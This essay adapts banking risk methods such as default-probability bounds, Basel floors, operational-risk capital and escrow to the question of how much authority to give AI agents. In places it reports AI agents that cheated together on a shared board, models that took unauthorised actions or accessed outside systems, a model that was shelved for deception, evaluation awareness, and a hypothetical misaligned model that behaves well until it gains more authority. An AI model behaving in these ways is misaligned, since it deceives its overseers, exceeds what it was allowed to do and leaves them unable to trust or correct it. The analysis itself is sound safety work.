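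The rate of joint failure depends on which agents are counted. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main period of the attack took part. Participants made up about 58% of all agents that used the board and at most a few per cent of all agents launched. Anderson suggests that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the 90% may overstate how readily an ordinary agent would join. No one ran the same tests without the board, so it is not known how many agents would have misbehaved alone.

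All three mechanisms seem to have contributed. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, which gave them a common reason to cheat. They shared methods on the board, and some assigned work to others. About 95% of the participants ran on one internal research model, but the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so agents on different models could work together. If the illustrative company's agents also worked together across models, dividing authority between Model A and Model B would not contain the damage. The company would have to compare its $50m capacity with the full $75m that all its agents can reach, including the unused credentials.

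## How banks estimate losses they have rarely seen

The illustrative company assumed its PD of 0.1%. If it tried to replace that with a measured figure, it would probably find no seriously misaligned actions in its records. Banks have the same problem with borrowers that hardly ever default, such as governments and large banks. They also have it with the largest losses from fraud, error and failed systems, which are so rare that a bank may have none of its own to study. Regulators still let banks estimate the PD of most of their safest borrowers, within limits. For fraud, error and failed systems, regulators let banks build statistical models for years and then withdrew them.

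### What a clean record proves

A low-default portfolio is a group of loans with few or no defaults. When there are none, dividing defaults by borrowers gives a PD of zero, which is not credible. Banks instead estimate the highest PD at which seeing no defaults would not be surprising.

If n borrowers default independently, each with probability p, the chance of seeing no defaults is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

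p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the PD were above the bound, at least one default would have occurred more than 95% of the time.

*Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Pluto and Tasche, 2005) applies this to 800 borrowers in three grades, none of whom defaulted during the year. The weakest grade has 300 borrowers, which gives a bound of 0.99%. The best grade has only 100, so its own record would give a bound of almost 3%, higher than the weakest grade's. Pluto and Tasche avoid this by assuming only that the best borrowers are no riskier than the others. All 800 then count as evidence about the best grade, and its bound falls to 0.37%. The method fails if the bank has ranked its borrowers wrongly.

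The result also depends on the confidence level. For the best grade, the bound is 0.09% at 50% confidence and 0.86% at 99.9%. Pluto and Tasche favour moderate levels because the usual alternative, an average of past default rates, is also quite likely to understate the true PD. In *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, Tasche (2011) notes that banks and supervisors often discuss which level to use, and offers a method that doesn't need one. The method starts by treating every PD from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the default record. If none of n borrowers defaults, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2), or about 0.12% for the 800 borrowers. A different starting assumption would give a different estimate.

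If the illustrative company's 250 agents went a year without an incident, the 95% upper bound on their PD would be 1.2%, twelve times the PD the company has assumed. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 agent-years without an incident. That would take 12 years with 250 agents, and the company would presumably have replaced both models by then.

Testing is much faster than waiting. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 independent trials, such as AI evaluations, without a failure, and the trials resemble its real work. The upper bound on its failure rate is then 0.03% per task, or 300 failures a year if it performs a million tasks. The true number could be zero, and Tasche's method would give an average of 100, but the trials cannot rule out 300. Lowering the bound to one expected failure a year would take three million trials without a failure.

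### When the trials are not independent

A year without defaults may mean that the borrowers are sound, or only that the economy was kind to them. To allow for this, Pluto and Tasche use the same single-factor model as the Basel capital formula. They calculate the chance of no defaults for each value of the common factor Y, average over all values, and find the p that makes the average 5%:

0.05 = average over Y of [1 − Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ × Y) / √(1−ρ))]^n

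The bound for the best grade rises from 0.37% to 1.31% with a correlation of 0.12, the lowest that Basel uses for large companies. For 10,000 clean trials of an agent, the same formula gives these results:

| Correlation between trials (ρ) | 95% bound per task | Average failures in a million tasks at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 0.12 | 0.18% | 1,800 |
| 0.24 | 0.7% | 7,000 |
| 0.5 | 6.5% | 65,000 |

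At a correlation of 0.5, the bound is more than 200 times as high as for independent trials. There would also be few failures under conditions like those of the test and a great many when conditions changed.

Trials can be correlated when they share a scenario. Suppose a developer writes 100 scenarios and runs each one 100 times. If the agent always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the 10,000 trials contain only 100 independent results. The bound on the failure rate is then about 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million tasks. The developer would learn more from writing new scenarios than from repeating the old ones.

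When a bank has observed five years without a default instead of one, Pluto and Tasche's bound for the best grade falls from 1.31% to 0.16%. The bound falls by a factor of eight with five times as much data because each year also brings different economic conditions. Pluto and Tasche assume that the common factor has a correlation of 0.3 from one year to the next and is almost independent after four years.

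This improvement would apply only partly to agents. If the shared cause of failure is a flaw in Model A, it is present every year until the developer changes the model. Further years would reveal the flaw only if they brought new circumstances that triggered it.

### Floors and other substitutes for data

The Basel Committee's guidelines chapter *Credit risk* (2026) lists several ways to make up for a shortage of default data. Banks can pool their data, combine similar grades of borrower, or calculate a probability of default over several years and convert it to an annual figure. Where outside support has kept borrowers from defaulting, a bank can count downgrades to the lowest rating short of default, as long as it works out how often those would lead to actual defaults. A company could similarly count agents' blocked attempts at unauthorised payments, but it would need to know how many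 would have caused serious harm.

If the PD estimate is too unreliable, the guidelines allow a bank to use the upper bound in the capital formula instead. For the illustrative company after one clean year, a ρ of 0.24 gives a bound of about 6.7% and a bad-year loss of about $14m, compared with $1.0m under the assumed PD of 0.1%. The company could survive either loss, but much of its apparent safety came from the assumed PD.

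The Basel Committee also sets a PD floor of 0.05%, or one default in 2,000 borrowers a year, for all loans except those to governments. A bank cannot use a lower figure, whatever its data suggest. The Committee's *Reducing variation in credit risk-weighted assets* (2016) states that the purpose of such floors is "a minimum level of conservatism". A bank would need about 6,000 independent borrower-years without a default to bring its 95% bound down to 0.05%, so a few years of its own records on a few hundred very safe borrowers could not justify a lower figure.

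Floors also counter banks' incentive to underestimate risk. The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) acknowledges that banks have this incentive when their own estimates determine their capital. The 0.05% floor has no particular relevance to agents, but a floor set by someone outside the project would at least stop a team that wanted more authority for its agents from arguing the PD down to zero.

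Banking Day's *Basel Committee to limit use of IRB* reports a proposal to bar banks from using their own models for loans to other banks and large companies, because the rarer defaults are, the more observations a reliable estimate needs. The final rules let banks keep estimating PD for these borrowers, but not LGD. The standard LGD for ordinary unsecured loans is 45% for loans to banks and 40% for loans to other companies.

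It makes statistical sense to be stricter about LGD, because borrowers who do not default still provide some evidence about PD, but a bank sees what it can recover only after a default. The company's assumed LGD of 50% has even less support than its PD. But the company can rehearse a recovery more easily than a bank can, for example by restoring a system from its backup.

### Modelling a loss that comes once in a thousand years

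The Basel Committee defines operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. It includes legal costs such as fines. If a bank's own AI agent misdirected payments, the bank would probably record an operational loss, so operational risk is a closer precedent for agents than lending is. The exposure is also hard to define in both cases. *Bank Capital for Operational Risk* (Ames, Schuermann and Scott, 2015) points out that a bank can remove credit risk by selling the loan but cannot cleanly remove operational risk, and that nobody knows in advance how much damage a rogue trader could do.

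The Basel II rules offered three ways to set capital for these losses. The simplest was 15% of a bank's average annual gross income. The most sophisticated was the Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA), under which the requirement was whatever the bank's own approved model produced. American regulators made the AMA compulsory for the largest banks. The model had to use four kinds of information:

- the bank's own past losses
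- losses at other banks
- scenarios, in which experts imagined losses that had not yet happened
- an assessment of the bank's controls and business conditions

Most banks turned these into a capital figure in the same way.

1. Sort past losses into groups by cause and line of business.
2. For each group, estimate how many losses occur in a year.
3. Fit a statistical distribution to the size of the losses.
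4. Simulate a large number of years, drawing a random number of losses and a random size for each.
5. Combine the groups and take the total that only one simulated year in 1,000 exceeds.

Many banks had no more than 10 or 15 years of data, so the third step largely determined the result. An invented example shows how uncertain that step is. Suppose a bank has ten losses a year with a median of $100,000. Their sizes follow a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve. The standard deviation of those logarithms, σ (sigma), determines how much larger the rare losses are than the typical ones. In an extreme year a single loss usually makes up most of the total. With ten losses a year, the one-in-a-thousand-year total is therefore close to the size that only one loss in 10,000 exceeds:

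one-in-a-thousand-year loss ≈ $100,000 × e^(3.72 × σ)

The required capital is $170m if σ is 2 and $1.1bn if σ is 2.5, although the typical loss is the same. Ten years of records would contain 100 losses. If the bank used them to estimate σ and got 2, the 95% range would be about 1.72 to 2.28, and the required capital could be between $60m and $480m.

Ames and colleagues found the same problem in real data. For one type of loss at an American bank, models that implied capital of $500m, $1bn and $5bn fitted the records almost equally well. Small changes in the data could move the estimate from one of these figures to another. Statisticians often stabilise a model by removing extreme values, but here they may be the most informative data.

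### Why the models did not settle the question

Banks lengthened their loss records by adding other banks' losses, but the added records lacked detail. The industry group ORX collected about 350,000 losses above €20,000 from 65 firms and removed details that could identify the firms. A bank could see the size, region, business line and type of a loss but not what had happened. Ames and colleagues explain that fines other banks paid for rigging the Libor interest rate could therefore raise the capital needed by a bank that had never helped to set the rate. Companies that pooled records of agent incidents would face the same trade-off, since a record without the model's name and the agent's permissions would be of little use to anyone else.

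Scenarios were the only way to include losses that no bank had yet suffered, but they depended on judgement. A bank that wanted to hold less capital could choose milder scenarios. According to Ames and colleagues, banks widely believed that American regulators would let scenarios and assessments of controls raise a bank's capital requirement but never lower it. That guarded against manipulation, but it gave banks no capital reduction for improving their controls.

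The models also generally assumed that one loss did not make another more likely. Careless mortgage lending before 2008 broke this assumption, because one widespread practice led to a long series of legal claims. A flaw in a widely used AI model could also cause a series of related losses.

The results varied greatly between banks. At eight large American banks in 2014, operational risk made up 16% to 32% of risk-weighted assets, the total on which capital requirements depend. The median was 24%, compared with an average of 13% at 16 large European, Australian and Canadian banks in 2012. Ames and colleagues think more conservative American models are a more likely explanation than American banks being twice as risky. However, these researchers had an interest in lower requirements. Two worked for a consultancy that advises banks, and State Street, the bank with the 32% share, supported the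 third's work.

The Basel Committee reached a similar view of the models for different reasons. Its *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed abolishing the AMA because the models were complex, could not be compared and had reduced confidence in banks' capital ratios. In 2017 the Committee added that some banks' capital had not covered their losses during the financial crisis, and that models struggled to predict losses such as fines for misconduct, so requirements could be too high at one bank and too low at another. The rules that removed internal models took effect in the Basel framework in January 2023.

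### A formula based on size and past losses

The replacement multiplies two numbers:

capital = business indicator component × internal loss multiplier

The business indicator component (BIC) measures the size of the business from its financial statements and rises faster than income for larger banks. The multiplier compares it with a loss component (LC), which the Basel Committee sets at 15 times the bank's average annual operational losses over the past ten years:

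multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (LC / BIC)^0.8)

For a bank with a business indicator component of €720m, the formula gives the following requirements.

| Average annual losses over ten years | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | €390m |
| €48m | 1.00 | €720m |
| €96m | 1.24 | €894m |

Past losses have a limited effect on the capital requirement. Doubling them from €48m to €96m a year raises required capital by 24%, and a bank with no losses must still hold 54% of the standard amount.

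National regulators can also fix the multiplier at one, so that the requirement depends only on the bank's size. According to ORX, which tracks these decisions, Canada counts past losses but Australia does not. The Institute of Operational Risk, a professional body, objects that a fixed multiplier turns the requirement into a tax that grows with the bank's size.

### What a measure of size can and cannot do

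When regulators withdrew the AMA, they accepted a crude measure that every bank could calculate and supervisors could check, rather than wait for better estimates of rare losses. This is a useful precedent for anyone who wants to limit agents' authority now. The leverage ratio puts a similarly crude limit on bank lending by requiring Tier 1 capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, however safe they seem. Money and Banking's *Basel's Refined Capital Requirements* presents it as a response to uncertainty about banks' risk estimates. The closest equivalent for agents would be based on the total amount they can reach and, like the large-exposure limit, would not require a PD.

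*Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (2016), by staff of the banks Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse, found that the draft of the new formula did not respond properly when a bank's risk changed and did not link managers' actions to capital. It also found that capital could vary more between banks than under the AMA, although reducing this variation was one of the main reasons for the change. Peters, Shevchenko and Hassani (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, also called the draft unstable and insensitive to risk. They preferred to keep internal models and standardise how banks built them.

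Some evidence suggests that how regulators measure risk affects behaviour. *Operational Risk Capital*, by Conlon, Huan and Ongena, compares Europe, where all banks had to hold capital for operational risk, with the United States, where only some did. Losses fell at the banks subject to the requirement, by an amount that depended on the measurement approach they used. A similar requirement for AI agents could therefore reduce losses even if it was imprecise, but a poorly chosen measure could make the reduction smaller.

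A measure based only on size would treat tested and untested models alike, so it would give companies little reason to pay for testing. Faster reviews would still lower the requirement.

Companies could also reduce the measured size without reducing the risk. If the measure were the number of agents, a company could replace ten agents with one that held all their permissions. If it were spending on AI, switching to a cheaper, less reliable model would lower the requirement. A measure of reach would be harder to manipulate, but a company could still leave systems off its list or undervalue them. Measured size also depends on definitions, even when it is based on banks' audited accounts. A&O Shearman's *BCBS finalises technical amendment to Basel framework* (2026) reports that the Basel Committee had to clarify how rental income from investment properties counts towards the business indicator,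 though this is not evidence of manipulation.

Adding past losses to the formula helps with frequent, moderate failures, since a company with careless agents would soon have a worse record than a careful one. It helps much less with a rare flaw in a shared model. If such a flaw has a 0.05% chance of appearing each year, there is a 99.5% chance that it won't appear in a decade. Under the Basel formula, a decade without losses would reduce the company's requirement by 46%, even though the flaw had become no less likely.

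A company could use estimates of misalignment while limiting their influence. Banks that use their own risk models must still count at least 72.5% of the risk-weighted assets that the standard approaches would give, so the models can reduce the total by at most 27.5%. Under the same rule, a company could give an agent somewhat more authority after good test results, but a mistaken estimate could not remove most of the limit on that authority.

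## Estimating the probability that a model is misaligned

A bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default, which under the Basel rules means that a payment is more than 90 days late or that the bank considers full repayment unlikely. "Misaligned" is less clearly defined for AI agents. It could refer to a hidden aim, a single harmful act or a sustained attempt to gain power, and each has a different probability.

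### What would count as a default

| Possible default | What the probability describes | Does a yearly rate fit? |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned disposition | Whether a model has an unintended aim at all | No, because the aim is there or not until the developer changes the model |
| A single harmful act | How often agents do something seriously wrong | Yes, if the company knows how many tasks they perform and under what conditions |
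| A sustained attempt to gain power | Whether a model starts one | Only in principle, because there is no record and the chance depends on opportunity |

Suppose there is a 10% chance that Model A has an unintended aim. A borrower with a yearly probability of default (PD) of 10% has a 19% chance of defaulting within two years, but the chance that Model A has the aim is still 10% in the second year unless someone has learned something new. Model A's 150 agents either all have the aim or all lack it, so the 10% does not mean that 15 of them have it.

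The illustrative company's PD refers to harmful acts. The two probabilities are related:

PD = chance of the disposition × chance that a model with it acts within the year

Two companies could reach the same probability of default (PD) of 0.1% from different estimates. The first puts the chance that its model has a misaligned disposition at 1%, and the chance that a model with that disposition acts on it within a year at 10%. The second puts these at 0.1% and 100%. After a year without incident, the first company should still put the chance of the disposition at 0.9%, so its PD has barely changed, while the second can rule the disposition out.

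Harmful acts are the easiest of the three to count, but their rate depends heavily on the denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with the model's cybersecurity safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The 95% range is about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent.

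Anthropic reached far lower rates in a wider search. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. A scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts had found three of them, or one in 47,000. Anthropic found the fourth in transcripts that this scan had missed, then searched about 481 million and found no others as severe. Four cases in 481 million is one in 120 million, but the rate is one in 2.3 million if we count only the 9.2 million transcripts that showed possible signs of internet access. A bank excludes people who have never borrowed from its default rate, and the company should likewise count only tasks in which an agent had a chance to do serious harm.

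These rates are weak evidence about attempts to gain power. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security, motivated reasoning by the models and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A model that breaks into a system to finish an exercise has acted harmfully, but it may have no interest in power afterwards. A patient attempt to gain power might produce fewer visible incidents.

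### How Anthropic judges the risk

AI developers have begun to publish their own assessments of misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers models that could use powerful access inside an organisation to tamper with its systems or decisions and so make later catastrophes more likely. It separates misalignment that Anthropic already knows about from misalignment it might have missed. Missed misalignment may be pervasive, appearing across many situations, or it may depend on a particular context.

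| Misalignment | Anthropic's judgement of the risk | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk resembles a bank's expected loss, since it combines the likelihood of misalignment with the harm it would do and the chance of preventing that harm. But Anthropic states its main claims and overall result in words rather than percentages. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company now rates the risk "low", up from "very low" in February. Anthropic added that the evidence could still plausibly support the older rating.

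A bank can calculate a PD for a credit grade from the share of past borrowers in that grade who defaulted, but there is no past group of "low" risk models from which to calculate one. The rating also covers only catastrophes. If purchasing agents diverted $20m from the illustrative company, the loss would be disastrous for the company but probably would not count as a catastrophe on Anthropic's scale. Anthropic considers a catastrophe less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from its own internal use, so the assessment is mostly about agents used inside Anthropic rather than those the company would use.

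The most important judgement in the table is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to exist without Anthropic's knowledge. Anthropic gives four reasons:

- Earlier models did not turn out to have it.
- When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were not subtle. Anthropic became less confident in this argument after the attack on Hugging Face.
- The training of the current models seems somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
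- The alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations of each model's behaviour, did not find it.

Several of these depend on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the oversight that would expose them. If a model could hide its aims well, a clean history and a clean assessment would both be weaker evidence, and their errors could be correlated, as loan defaults can be. Suppose the history and the assessment would each miss a severely misaligned model 20% of the time. Both would miss it 4% of the time if their errors were independent, but 20% of the time if a model able to deceive one could always deceive the other.

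Anthropic had made a firmer statement in its April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Anthropic concluded that this model had no undiscovered tendencies that would make it riskier. That conclusion relied on the assessment being likely to detect a coherently misaligned model. Redwood also suggests that such assessments are not yet critical, because models at that level of capability seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe even before anyone tests them. On that view, the low risk rating comes mainly from a prior judgement about what the models can do, and the tests add less than their prominence implies.

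### What outside reviewers disputed

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has reviewed several of these assessments. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August misalignment section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication but redacted nothing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes the review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low.

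METR (2026) had raised a more specific objection in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment, or how likely it was to catch a misaligned model. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, may have reduced that sensitivity. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

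A reviewer's conclusion can also depend on what the developer shows them. In May, METR (2026) assessed a different part of Anthropic's February report, on the risk from AI that automates research. On the published evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating of "very low", but Anthropic had also supplied non-public material. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR had extensive internal data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models available in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

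Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared evaluators embedded in AI companies to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the industry, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR holds. The last point weakens the analogy most, because a bank needs its supervisor's approval before it can use its own PD estimates and cannot dismiss the supervisor for refusing. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review, but according to the commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not requested one for the August report.

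Supervisors can also compare estimates across banks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is an early attempt to do this for AI. It is a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Repeating it would at least show whether the developers mean the same thing by "low".

### Why expert forecasts are not PDs

CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports a more alarming estimate from a senior researcher at Anthropic, which rates misalignment risk "low".

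The forecast does not contradict Anthropic's rating, because the August report assesses particular models that existed by 15 July, while the forecast covers AI in general, including systems that may be built later.

The company could not use such a forecast as the PD for its refund agents, even after converting it to an annual rate. If a 10% chance applied to the next three years, for example, the rate would be about 3.5% a year. But the disaster might begin with a future model that the company never buys, and Model B could process refunds faithfully until it happened. Model B's agents could also steal $5m without any wider catastrophe. And loss-absorbing capacity would be of no use to the company if AI killed everyone.

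Such forecasts matter more for deciding what developers should be allowed to build. A company setting a limit on refunds needs to know how likely a much smaller event is under its own permissions and safeguards, and there is no reason to expect that probability to rise and fall with the forecasts.

### Each new model is a new borrower

The Basel Committee requires at least five years of data to estimate a probability of default, but few companies will keep an AI model that long. The August report covers Anthropic's models up to 15 July, so a customer who upgrades soon after publication is using a model that the report did not assess.

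When banks lend to new firms, they look at the owners' past businesses, at similar firms and at the accounts. Anthropic likewise treats its experience with earlier models as evidence about new ones, because it trains them in similar ways. But it acknowledges that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, and a predecessor's good record would not reveal this.

A customer who had estimated the PD of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra from earlier models would have set it too low. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones. OpenAI had described it as state of the art in areas including software engineering and cybersecurity, and had planned to release it in October 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company dropped the release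 in September on safety grounds. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back.

The case also shows that alignment tests can find problems. The results led OpenAI to reject the model, much as a bank turns down an applicant, without anyone having to estimate the probability of harm. Jackson welcomes the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. Commercial incentives support that argument, because a developer that loses sales by failing its own model has a reason to set an easier test next time.

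A developer that shelves a model may still be exposed to it. If its staff keep using the model, the model's agents may still reach valuable systems. Jain said that OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well as for users.

### Models that recognise a test

A bank can check whether a loan applicant has exaggerated their income by looking at payslips and tax returns. But in an alignment test, the main evidence is the model's own behaviour, and a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in actual use.

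When a newer model behaves better in tests, it can be hard to tell whether it has improved or has recognized the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports on the later investigations of the AISI incident. Anthropic and AISI both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagreed about whether the newer models had benefited from better training or had noticed they were being evaluated. Better training would justify a lower PD, but evaluation awareness would justify no reduction and might justify an increase, because a model that behaves well only under observation is harder to supervise. Anthropic's August report acknowledges as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

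Tests also change the group of models that reaches customers. Suppose ten of 100 models are seriously misaligned. Five of the ten misbehave in testing, so their developers withhold them. The other five recognise the tests and pass. Customers can choose from the remaining 95 models, of which five, or 5.3%, are misaligned. The tests have nearly halved the risk, but they cannot detect the five misaligned models still on sale, so a customer who repeats them will learn nothing.

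More realistic tests would help, such as those built from records of ordinary work. But a test involving a dangerous power must either offer the model real power, which is risky, or simulate it, which the model may detect.

### A model that waits

A misaligned model does not even need to recognise tests if it simply waits until it has more authority. To see how much a clean record proves, let p be the initial suspicion that a model is misaligned, and let m be the chance that a misaligned model would pass every task. If a sound model always passes, the suspicion that remains afterwards is

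p × m / (p × m + 1 − p)

The table starts with a suspicion of 1% and assumes 1,000 clean tasks.

| How a misaligned model would behave | Chance of 1,000 clean tasks | Remaining suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves at random in 1% of tasks | 0.004% | 1 in 2.3 million |
| The same, but behaves well in the 90% of tasks it takes for tests | 37% | 0.4% |
| Waits for high stakes but slips in one task in 10,000 | 90% | 0.9% |
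| Waits for high stakes and never slips | 100% | 1% |

A model that misbehaves at random on 1% of tasks would complete 1,000 tasks cleanly with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004, so a clean record of that length nearly rules out such a model. A model that always behaves well while waiting for an opportunity to misbehave would pass a million tasks as easily as a thousand, so a 1% estimated probability that the model is waiting would remain 1%. The zero-failure bounds that banks use for safe borrowers do not help with this kind of model, because they are valid only if the next task is like the previous ones.

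Lenders know a human version of this, called bust-out fraud. A customer borrows small amounts and repays them on time until the bank raises the credit limit, then borrows up to the new limit and disappears. Banks can estimate how common it is because they have seen many cases. They also have evidence that does not depend on the customer's payment record, such as a false address.

If a model waits to act until it has enough authority, its PD depends on exposure, which is an extreme form of wrong-way risk. Suppose, for example, that there is a 1% chance that Model A is waiting, and that the level of authority at which it would act is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $100m. If the company grants the authority all at once and recovers half of any damage, the result is as follows.

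| Authority given to Model A | Chance that it acts | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| $12.5m | 0.125% | $7,800 |
| $25m | 0.25% | $31,250 |
| $50m | 0.5% | $125,000 |

Doubling the authority here quadruples the expected loss, because the company has more at stake and the model is more likely to act. With a fixed PD, the expected loss would only double. A PD estimated from years of work with $12.5m of authority would be useless for deciding whether to grant $50m.

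A model might not wait so well, because it would have to distinguish real authority from an imitation, and every copy would have to hide the same aim in every conversation. Developers also replace models often, so a model that waited too long might lose its chance. Anthropic argues that a model trying to cause harm would probably have to make several attempts, and that its own monitoring would probably catch at least one.

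Long use provides some evidence against imperfect waiting, if someone would notice a slip. A model that slips in one task in 10,000 has a 90% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without slipping, but almost no chance of completing 100,000. METR was therefore justified in giving some weight to Opus 4.6's weeks of public use, although that use could not distinguish a sound model from one that waited without slipping.

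### Setting limits without a reliable PD

A company can use a wide range of probabilities if every value in the range leads to the same decision. Suppose the illustrative company has reduced Model A's authority to $12.5m, the large-exposure limit, and Model A's agents earn it $300,000 a year more than the best alternative would. If the agents all misused their authority, the company would lose $6.25m after recovering half. Using Model A is worthwhile on average as long as the yearly chance of this loss is below 4.8%, which is $300,000 divided by $6.25m. If the company's advisers disagree about whether the chance is 0.1% or 2%, they don't need to settle the argument, because both figures are below 4.8%. A range of 1% to 10% includes values on both sides of that threshold, so the company should cut the exposure or look for better evidence.

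That comparison makes sense only for losses the company can survive, so the large-exposure limit has to come first.

Audits of a model's internals could provide evidence about waiting that clean tasks cannot, however many the model completes. Researchers examine the calculations inside the model for signs of deception or hidden aims, which may be present even when it behaves faultlessly. Suppose an audit detects half of all waiting models and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound ones. If the company put the probability that Model A is waiting at 1% before the audit, a pass would lower that estimate to about 0.5% and a fail would raise it to about 9%.

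The 50% detection rate is the weak point in that calculation. To measure it, researchers need models they know are hiding something, and so far they have had to create these on purpose. An audit that works on these models may still miss an aim that arose by accident in ordinary training. A cautious company would therefore reduce an agent's authority sharply after a failed audit but increase it only a little after a clean one.

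The same caution applies to raising an agent's limits because it has behaved well, which is how experienced users already extend authority to agents. This is reasonable where the concern is ordinary mistakes, since an agent that has paid 10,000 invoices correctly will probably pay the next one correctly. But a misaligned model might behave well while it waits for a chance to do harm. For misalignment, the company could instead raise a limit when it has shortened the time between reviews or shown that it can recover more of a loss, since both reduce the damage such a model could do.

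## Collateral, reserves and insurance for losses caused by agents

A company can recover more of a loss if it arranges beforehand for someone else to pay. Banks do this when they take collateral or a guarantee. Two proposals from 2026 would similarly back agents' actions with money, and some insurers already cover AI losses.

### Escrow, collateral and an underwriter

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for paying agents and compensating their customers. When an agent prepares a slide deck, the customer risks only the fee, so the standard places the fee in escrow, where a third party holds it until the work passes a check. Escrow is not enough when an agent handles the customer's own money, because the customer must release it before anyone can check the result. For these jobs, the standard adds an underwriter, who takes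 on the risk in return for a premium and may require collateral from the agent's provider.

Hua and colleagues follow a customer called Andy, who wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars.

1. Andy's AI assistant offers a fee of $0.50. The provider asks for $2, and both sides sign an agreement at that price.
2. The assistant places the $2 in escrow.
3. The underwriter offers to cover the $10 for a premium of $0.20 if the provider puts up $1 as collateral. Andy pays the premium and the provider locks up the $1.
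4. The assistant approves the release of the $10, and either Andy or the underwriter must approve it too. The provider's agent then exchanges the money and submits the bank's receipt.
5. An evaluator compares the receipt with the agreement. If the job succeeded, the provider receives its fee and gets its collateral back. If it failed, Andy gets the fee back and can claim for the lost money, up to the limit of the cover.

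If Andy declines the premium or the provider refuses to post collateral, the job can go ahead only if Andy explicitly accepts the whole risk.

Suppose the agent loses all $10. If the collateral covers the first $1, the underwriter pays the other $9, so the underwriter breaks even on a $0.20 premium when this happens on about 2.2% of jobs. The collateral reduces the underwriter's loss given default (LGD) from 100% to 90%. It also gives the provider a reason to use a reliable agent. A misaligned agent, however, has no obvious reason to care whether its provider loses the collateral. The arrangement depends on the evaluator, which should not run on the same model as the agent.

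### What the simulation found

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs in which customers' money was at risk. The median job involved about $55, and the average chance of failure was 15%. The underwriter required more collateral for riskier jobs and charged a premium equal to its expected payout plus a margin. Customers bought cover if it cost less than the loss they expected. Providers became less willing to post collateral as the required amount grew.

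With no margin, customers chose cover for 45% of jobs and their average loss fell by 61%, but the underwriter finished $1,412 in debt. When the premium was twice the expected payout, customers chose cover for only 13% of jobs and their average loss fell by 24%. The underwriter did best with a margin of 60%, finishing with $9,431.

Hua and colleagues are right that an underwriter needs a margin, but the $1,412 loss they cite as evidence was bad luck. A premium with no margin equals the average payout, so another run could have ended in profit.

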